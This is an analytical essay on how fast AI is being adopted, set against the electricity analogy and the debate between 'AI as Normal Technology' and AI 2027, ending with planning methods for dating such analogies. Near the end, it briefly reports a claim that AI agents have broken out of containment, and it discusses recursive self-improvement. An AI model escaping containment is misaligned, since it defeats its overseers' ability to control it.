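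David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War and attribute it to a new kind of factory that saved capital as well as labour. Counting the firms that had an electric motor in 1905 would have given very little indication of when that surge would come.

### Four meanings of adoption

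People use "adoption" to mean at least four things. A worker has access to AI if they can use it when they want to. Any use means a person or firm has used it at least once in some period. Intensity is how much work people do with it, usually counted in hours. Reorganised production means a firm has changed how it works to suit the technology, as factory owners did when they built single-storey factories.

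Measures of AI adoption can give very different results, as an invented economy shows. It has 100 shops with five workers each and one company with 500 workers, and everyone works 40 hours a week. The company buys AI software for all its staff, and 50 of them use it for one hour a week. Half the country's workers now have access to AI, 5 per cent use it, and it is used in 0.125 per cent of all working hours. Only one firm in 101 has adopted AI, and that firm has not changed how it works.

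The real American figures have a similar spread.

| Meaning | What researchers counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of the workforce at firms that have adopted AI | – | 78% (published April 2026) |
| Any use | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) |
| Any use | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% (mid-2024) | 40.5% (August 2026) |
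| Intensity | Share of all work hours spent using generative AI | 4.1% (2024) | 5.3% (August 2026) |
| Intensity | Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% (2024) | 2.1% (August 2026) |
| Reorganised production | Firms saying AI had changed their headcount | 5.4% (winter 2023–24) | 4.3% (winter 2025–26) |

TechInformed reports that the access figure comes from a staff note by the Federal Reserve (2026), which compared three surveys. The figure is a generous measure because a worker at an adopting firm may never have used the software.

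### Firms and workers that use AI at all

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent by late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. Because the question changed, the earlier and later figures do not form a single series.

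Growth in AI use, as measured by the broader question, has sped up. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists every reading since the change, use rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May 2026 and by 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks, to reach 24.6 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reported that firms' own plans pointed to only about 22 per cent by the autumn, although such plans had been about right a year earlier.

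The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. An executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new wording does not seem to have confused many people.

Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9 per cent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the figure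 covers only the firms in Ramp's data. Large firms use AI more, so estimates also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. In the winter of 2025–26, the 18 per cent of firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers.

Company revenue is a rougher check. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though the company says it is growing rapidly. A widely reported September figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full. Revenue also includes payments from people who use a chatbot at home, so it can't show how many organisations have changed how they work.

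Surveys of workers show a rise in generative AI use followed by a possible dip. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their job rose from 33.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, gives only 40.5 per cent for August 2026. The share did not dip the previous summer, so holidays are not an obvious explanation, but the fall could be noise. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large firms giving up AI, yet by October 2026 about 41 per cent of them were using it, though that figure is based on the broader question.

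Survey results also depend on which question is asked. The think tank EIG (2026) points out that some workers don't know they are using AI, because it is built into other software. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (August 2026) reported Census data in which about 55 per cent of workers said they used AI on the job. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, surveys give conflicting results on whether AI use at work is rising.

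Generative AI is spreading fast by historical standards if any use counts as adoption. By the Harvard tracker's estimate, it reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive while chatbots are cheap or free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each.

### Hours of use and changes to the work

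Workers still use AI for a small share of their hours, although that share has grown proportionally somewhat faster than the share of workers who use it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of work hours spent using generative AI at 4.1 per cent in 2024 and 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, with the August figure a percentage point lower. If the 40.5 per cent of workers who use it work 40-hour weeks, they use it for about five hours a week and save about two. The time saved is approximate because workers estimate it themselves. In a February Gallup poll, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, half of employees used AI at work but only 28 per cent did so daily or weekly.

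Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They showed workers up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI. An earlier version of the paper reported that in 80 per cent of occupations and 40 per cent of tasks, at least one worker in five used AI. In most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half did, even among people doing very similar work.

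No official survey counts the firms that have rebuilt their work around AI, so the evidence is indirect. Bonney and colleagues analysed about 117,000 business responses to a Census Bureau survey, a response rate of roughly one in ten. Among firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three business functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Most of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a few.

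Employment has hardly changed either. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 per cent of firms said AI had increased their employment over six months and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. Two years earlier the shares were 2.8 and 2.6 per cent. These are presumably shares of the firms that use AI, since only about 5 per cent of all firms used it in the earlier winter. Headcount is an imperfect sign of reorganisation, because a firm can rearrange its work and keep the same staff.

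Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Those who used AI themselves averaged about an hour and a half a week. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, less than half a per cent a year.

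*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more business functions, and invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts. Once Bonney and colleagues allowed for these factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with cuts. This closely fits David's history, in which electric motors changed little until factories were rearranged. But the result is a correlation, and some firms may have invested in AI because they already planned to cut jobs.

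### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Narayanan and Kapoor use this phrase for the gap between offering people a capability and having them use it productively. A company can quickly add a new capability to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but they argue that what matters is how many people use it, for how long and for what.

Their most striking example is now out of date. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Then GPT-5 arrived with software that picked the model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything and no organisation had to change, so some of the apparent slowness of diffusion came from a setting that few people changed. A developer can remove that kind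 of barrier in a day, but it can't reorganise its customers' firms that quickly.

They also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix charged a subscription. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. Growth then sped up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put weekly users at 800 million in October 2025. But the main objection to the chart, that user counts are not good evidence about how firms work, still stands.

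In 2025, Narayanan cited an estimate that people used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, which also looks low beside the latest figure of 5.3 per cent. Most of the difference isn't growth. The later series from the same survey already gives 4.1 per cent for 2024, so the share rose by between a quarter and a half over two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels faster than earlier technologies. Their explanation is that people who got the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper, whereas everyone can now try a new AI capability on the day of its release. People therefore constantly have to decide whether to use new capabilities, even if they usually decide not to.

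### The most eager adopters

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks the most aggressive users, rather than the average firm, determine how fast AI is adopted. In its 2025 piece *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious institutions. A hospital needed meetings, a budget and training to adopt software that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any of these, and may not tell the hospital.

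Alexander and colleagues cite surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62 per cent of programmers used AI to write code, and 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In their scenario, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology best and can use it to build the next version.

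They also reject hours as a measure of importance. When asked how to calculate tariffs, several chatbots gave a formula like the one behind the Trump administration's 2025 tariffs. The government denies having used AI, but if an official had, a single session would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours in the surveys.

This objection is strong when the conclusion is about a small group. Slow adoption by the average firm is weak evidence about how fast AI companies can improve their models or how soon an army will use them. Reports from inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents now do a large share of the research work, support the AI Futures Project on that point. The objection is weaker for national productivity, which is an average over all employers, so a few fast adopters can raise it only in proportion to their size.

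The evidence on individuals is mixed. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August, counting use at home as well as at work. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks where the firm has not formally adopted it, but this kind of use had no separate link with job cuts.

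Electrification also had early adopters. In David's account, fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway, including makers of electrical machinery, electrified first. Other manufacturers still took decades. The AI companies' head start would speed up adoption elsewhere only if more capable AI removed the obstacles that hold other organisations back.

### Software, medicine, law and schools

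Adoption varies widely between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that in spring 2026 about 40 per cent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with about 14 per cent in retail.

Reorganised production is easiest to find in software. StrongDM, whose agents write and test code that no person reviews, has done something like build the single-storey factory. Software suits this because it is already on a computer, automated tests can quickly find many of its faults, and nobody needs a licence to write it. Many other software firms have agents that write code quickly but still use a review process designed for people, much like factories that bought the motor and kept the belts. A forecast that software firms will need decades to reorganise is already wrong for some of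 them.

In early October 2026, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, according to Kent Applied, three points more than businesses in general. Nursing homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Changing how medicine works takes much longer than starting to use AI. The Swedish mammography trial, for instance, reported on missed cancers more than three years after recruiting its last participant. Bick and colleagues find low adoption in work that involves care or safety, and suggest that liability may be one reason.

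The AI Futures Project cites a study in which AI use among legal professionals went from 19 to 79 per cent in a single year, which is very fast adoption if any use counts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the gain from using AI to disappear, because lawyers compete with each other. If both sides in a dispute can draft twice as many documents, both will have twice as many to read, and the court will be no quicker. So although a forecast that lawyers would be slow to try AI has failed, lawsuits may well go on taking months or years.

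A job's suitability for AI doesn't reliably predict how many of its workers use AI. Bick and colleagues compared their results with several published scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Each score explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, while people with more freedom in their jobs often used it more.

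School authorities have deliberately held adoption back. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A better model won't end either ban, although a vote or a change of leadership could. Students can still ask a chatbot for help at home, so teaching may stay much the same while homework changes.

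## Does greater capability by itself end the analogy?

Much of the dispute about comparing AI with past technologies concerns how many obstacles to AI adoption are like a school ban, which better models can't lift. If most are, the comparison with electricity can hold however much models improve. If better AI can do the work that slows adoption, the comparison will expire once AI is good enough.

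### Obstacles outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape its effects. They thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if developers achieved recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

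By July 2026 that caution had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

His main evidence was software engineering, which he divides into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result. Delivery includes testing the software, fitting it into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to answer for it. Agents have greatly sped up the writing, but that was only about a third of the work. If a share s of the work comes to take no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, output can rise at most by a factor of

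1 / (1 − s)

With s at one third, the limit is 1.5.

Narayanan's historical examples are uneven. Translation software was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed about the same. The number of radiologists has grown since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would soon be nearly extinct. But Narayanan also cited the growth in bank teller jobs after cash machines were introduced, and left out that those jobs have been falling since about 2010. That analogy had already expired when he used it to defend another.

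Some historians of technology share his view of the present. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

### Normal until AI matches the best people

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The other signatories were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two sides together. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top people, and so do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would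 not be normal if anyone developed and deployed it within the next decade.

Their reason is that when AI takes over one task, the people who did it move to another, and whatever AI can't yet do limits the overall pace. Strong AGI would learn the new task at least as well as those people could, so switching would no longer help.

The formula above shows why the change might come late and then fast. Automating half the work can at most double output, while automating nine-tenths can multiply it by at most ten, and 99 per cent by at most a hundred. Most of the effect comes with the last few tasks, but some comes earlier, which fits a footnote in which the AI 2027 authors said that AI might stop being normal "somewhat before" the first strong AGI.

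Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this arithmetic and still disagree with AI 2027 about what makes up the remainder. AI 2027 treats it as tasks that AI will eventually learn. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it is waiting, as in the example of the legal case that faster drafting hardly shortens.

They also doubt that a laboratory could produce strong AGI by itself, because they think AI would need a long period of feedback from real use, as self-driving cars did. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On that view, self-driving cars took two decades because older methods needed so much data, and better AI may need far less. That is a good reply where learning causes the delay, but faster learning doesn't shorten other delays, such as the wait for a court date.

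### Different in kind already

Another argument is that the comparison with electricity didn't expire, because it was never sound. Factories were slow to adopt electricity because their owners had to rebuild them around the electric motor. The AI Futures Project says AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that people can fit it into their work as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

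Freelance work is a good test of this because the client sends a brief, gets back finished files and has nothing to reorganise. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Their success rate rose steeply, from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, but they still failed at about five projects in six. In another essay, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that if AI advances as much as he expects, people can't treat it as a normal technology.

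Comparing AI to a person also gives some reason to expect delay. New employees may be able to do the work on their first day but still take months to learn how a firm operates, while the firm decides what to let them see and sign. An AI that joins a firm as a person does will face some of the same delays, although the firm can copy what one AI has learned to all the others.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will come to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. The blogger sees no reason why it shouldn't, because developers can pay people to let them record any task and train the next model on the recordings. That is a plausible route, but it gives no date, and it leaves out the delays that have nothing to do with ability.

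### Which obstacles could better AI remove?

Connecting a new system to old software is mostly programming, and agents are good at programming, so better AI should shorten that work. Better AI helps less where nobody has written down how the work is done. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, describes ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research projects in eleven sciences. Testers gave AI systems varying amounts of help, from the full written procedure down to only the goal and the data. Scores dropped sharply when testers removed the written procedure, and removing the remaining help made little further difference. Hospitals and law firms depend on much unwritten knowledge, which someone would have to write down or let an AI observe.

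Checking is the shared fact that better AI threatens most directly. With e and d again standing for the fault rate and the detection rate, L for the loss from a fault that gets through and k for the cost of one review, reviewing an output pays if

e × d × L > k

Suppose a fault costs a firm $1,000, a review costs $20 and reviewers catch 60 per cent of faults. When 5 per cent of outputs are faulty, each review prevents $30 of loss on average, so it is worth doing. When 1 per cent are faulty, it prevents only $6, and a firm that counts its costs will stop reviewing. That would be reasonable, because the total cost of reviews and missed faults would be $10 an output, down from $40 when 5 per cent were faulty and the firm reviewed them all.

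The result depends heavily on L, the cost of a fault to the firm. If a fault costs $100,000, reviewing pays until the fault rate drops below about 0.03 per cent. But if the firm bears only $100 of a $1,000 loss and its customers bear the rest, reviewing doesn't pay even at the original fault rate. As AI improves, firms have less reason to check its work, but liability law can give them a reason to continue. Narayanan thinks that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: general-purpose, fully automated, and suitable for high-stakes work.

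Whether AI can bring about its own adoption depends on what people let it do. Agents can already install software, and a personal agent can buy things under its owner's general permission. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. A new company run largely by AI could also take customers from older firms, so the economy could change without those firms reorganising. Narayanan answers that letting AI own and run companies would be disastrous for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI behaved well, and that policy should prevent it. He may be right, but a forecast that relies on such a policy depends on how likely governments are to adopt it.

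| Obstacle | Could better AI remove it? | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting AI to old software | Mostly | Getting access and approval |
| Unwritten knowledge | Partly, by observing people at work | Persuading people to share what they know |
| Unreliable output | Yes, though reliability has improved slowly so far | Convincing buyers and regulators |
| Cost of review | Yes, by making fewer mistakes | Changing the law where it requires a person |
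| Clinical trials | Partly, by choosing better drugs to test | Waiting to see what happens to patients |
| Long-range weather forecasts | No, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too large | – |

Narayanan's main example of a limit that a laboratory can't overcome with more computing is clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat such a bottleneck as only the starting point of analysis. They ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, perhaps with more computer simulation, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such questions. They still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. But if their reforms succeed, the delays their forecast depends on will shorten.

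### Self-improvement as the end condition

Both sides say recursive self-improvement might end the comparison, but it would be hard to tell when it had happened. Narayanan describes a range. At one end, a language model suggests changes to AI training, and a program tests them and keeps those that work. He considers this little more than an old technique for tuning software. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI.

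Developers are already somewhere along that range. In February 2026 OpenAI said its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped engineer itself, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). In July the company said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though it left this out of the model's 81-page system card.

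Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the more demanding end of the range. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each one. The original researchers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The graders gave the two results overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

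The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and carried on. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run of one question, with a different model and different software, went wrong in much the same ways.

The experiment was small, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan helped run it. It is still good evidence that AI could not replace researchers in the summer of 2026. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test.

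Narayanan's condition has a further problem, because the AI Futures Project expects research to speed up continuously, without a discontinuity. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but nobody would want to ski down. If that is right, a person waiting for a break in the trend might never see one. Narayanan also said in the same keynote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) wouldn't immediately put people out of work. He treats RSI, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence as four kinds of progress, none of which implies another, so it is unclear which event would make him give up the framework.

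### What has happened to the dated predictions

The signatories of the joint statement agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, this prediction was wrong within a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the company had "annihilated" his field.

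In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted separate proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about which formulas are hard to compute. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists both among the results of a single week.

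Someone defending the prediction could point to the word "independently", since a person worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis and a Stanford physicist spent months with GPT-6 Astra on a proposal about quantum gravity. But Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm without human input. That algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same conjecture about logic problems that OpenAI's AI refuted in October.

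People did choose the problems. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide for themselves what they want their subject to become. But choosing the problem can't be the test of independence, since a person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would get full credit even though Riemann posed it.

The word "science" is open to more interpretation. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász says pure mathematics lies on the border between science and art and, unlike most sciences, is not experimental. A computer can check a proof, but testing a new drug requires a laboratory and patients. The prediction is therefore refuted for mathematics and theoretical computer science but still open for experimental science.

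This pattern fits Narayanan's distinction between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI advances quickly, and open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November of a "growing chasm" between the two. The results fit less well with Narayanan's remark in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of scientific creativity, because Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, found clever new ideas in OpenAI's papers. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects some once people understand the ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would lead one to expect a huge advance in capability to have little immediate effect on the economy, so the failed prediction about science does little to weaken their forecast about work.

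Their 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think such events are partly unpredictable and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

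A second comparison is closer to what they predicted. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals' lead was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

If human forecasters are near the limit, the bots should catch up and then stop, as they seem to have done in 2026. But if there is no such limit, the bots would also draw level with humans on their way past them. The AI Futures Project doubts that the limit is at the human level, because the best human forecasters have kept improving, from pundits to individual "superforecasters" to teams of them. Two nearly level seasons can't settle the question, but a clear and repeated lead for the bots would refute the prediction.

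Whether AI can outperform trained people at forecasting depends partly on whether those people can use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools that improve human abilities. If the forecasters can consult the best AI, it can outperform them only when their input makes its forecasts worse. In freestyle chess, human input eventually made the engines' play worse.

The signatories also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo seems to have dropped that view. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that he now sees a more than 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, the researcher who debated him, puts the chance at about 20 per cent.

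| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| In early 2029 AI can't independently discover new science | Major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Refuted there, open for experimental science |
| In early 2029 people still do most work | Workers use generative AI for about 5 per cent of their hours | Intact |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | One signatory now thinks it more likely than not | Strained |
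| Until strong AGI, AI can't work on its own for long periods | Agents carried out the engineering of research projects over several days | Strained |
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting | A contest win and a tie with professionals | Strained |

Two other passages in the statement are too hedged to be proven wrong. The signatories thought it possible that AI would match the best people on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

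Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. They say the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 were eerily accurate, but his predictions about society were mostly wrong, as he has conceded. By contrast, the joint statement's expectations about work have so far held up better than its expectations about what AI can do.

### Why "AGI" makes a poor expiry date

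The arrival of AGI would be a hard cutoff to use for comparisons with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people may not know whether somebody has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the idea is so imprecise. Some definitions require humanlike ability across many kinds of thinking, while others require only that AI can do a wide range of valuable work. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in the sense that today's models could transform the economy after a couple of decades of adoption, but he thinks humanlike AI is still a long way off. Someone who had planned to drop an analogy when AGI arrived could therefore cite him both for dropping it now and for keeping it.

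A stricter definition, such as the one in the joint statement, doesn't remove the difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, so on their view no laboratory test could establish that it had arrived. Estimates of the date also change. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. A year later Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

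People also revise what they will accept as a milestone. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. He writes that both have now happened, and that some sceptics respond by naming something AI hasn't done yet.

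Even if everyone could recognise a milestone such as strong AGI, it would give only one date, and the facts that these analogies depend on stop being true at different times. In chess, human help stopped improving the engines' play in one-minute games years before it did in games played over months. Some software firms have already stopped reading the code that their agents write, while Swedish radiologists still look at every mammogram. An expiry date set at strong AGI would be too late for an analogy that assumes people read the code, and might be too early for one that depends on how long a drug trial takes.

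## How can an analogy be dated?

The facts behind an analogy stop being true at different times, so each has to be dated separately. Officials and military planners have long made plans that also depend on assumptions that may stop being true, and two of their methods work for analogies too. One is a question that a professor of public health asked at a 1976 meeting about influenza. The other is a planning method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army.

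### Alexander's question

In early 1976 a flu virus that normally infects pigs made 13 soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one of them died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the US health department, reconstructs how the outbreak led the government to plan to vaccinate every American. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million people in the United States. But according to the chapter *The New Flu*, investigators had found the new virus spreading between people only at Fort Dix.

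On 10 March, advisers to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) met to decide what to do. Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Sencer Decides*, a New York Times reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. Most of the advisers seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they didn't discuss their estimates with each other.

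David Sencer, the CDC's director, then asked the administration for one "go or no go" decision on making the vaccine and giving it to 213 million people in three months. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks to buy the eggs in which vaccine grows, but the injections could have waited for a second outbreak. President Gerald Ford backed the whole plan. No pandemic came, and officials suspended the injections in December. According to the introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair*, they withheld the remaining vaccine because of a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them.

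The 1918 pandemic was the source of this analogy, and the 1976 virus was the target. The viruses were related, and both could pass from person to person. Nobody knew whether the new virus would spread beyond the camp or be as deadly as the 1918 one, and swine flu had been mild when doctors last saw it in people, in the 1920s. A good answer to Alexander would have specified what evidence on spread and severity would change the plan.

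Neustadt and the historian Ernest May named this "Alexander's question" in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time* and urged policymakers to ask it routinely. They thought it would reveal the past cases that people were relying on without saying so. In the 1978 version, in the chapter *Reflections*, the question is which evidence, on which things, when and why, would make the group change course, and to what. Ford had no such list of evidence. The only uncertainty he had mentioned in March was whether a pandemic would come. That was still possible when summer arrived with no new cases, so he had no grounds for reconsidering.

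Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made the injections depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. CDC staff had already rejected waiting, because a vaccine takes two weeks to protect people and flu can spread through a city in that time. Sceptics in the state health services later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared. That may have been too slow, and a trigger is useful only if people can still act after it goes off.

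### Assumption-based planning

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method they developed while helping the Army plan up to 30 years ahead. They define an assumption as a statement about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and consider it important if the plans would have to change significantly if it were false. Dewar (2002), in a book with the same title, calls these important assumptions "load-bearing".

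When they applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was important because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if it were false. Another was that the Army would fight alongside allies. The doctrine would work without allies, so that assumption was not important in this sense, however much the Army cared about it.

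The second step is to ask which important assumptions could plausibly fail within the planning period. Almost any assumption fails eventually, so the question makes sense only for a stated period. Dewar and colleagues warn planners not to underestimate how quickly things could change, and mention the Swiss watchmakers who made the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity, and lost their lead to Japan.

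The remaining steps are to define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Suppose a government puts off retraining programmes because it expects firms to adopt AI slowly. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption is becoming less safe, such as a jump in the hours people spend using AI. A shaping action helps to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better. Narayanan's proposal to stop AI from owning companies would be one, since it would protect slower firms from AI-owned competitors. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. The government could design and cost the retraining programmes now, so that they could start within months.

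### A date stamp for the electricity analogy

A date stamp uses both methods to record what an analogy depends on and when to check it again. Alexander's question supplies the indicator and the threshold, and assumption-based planning supplies the fact the analogy depends on and the period. The stamp also needs to name the analogy's source and the systems its conclusion covers.

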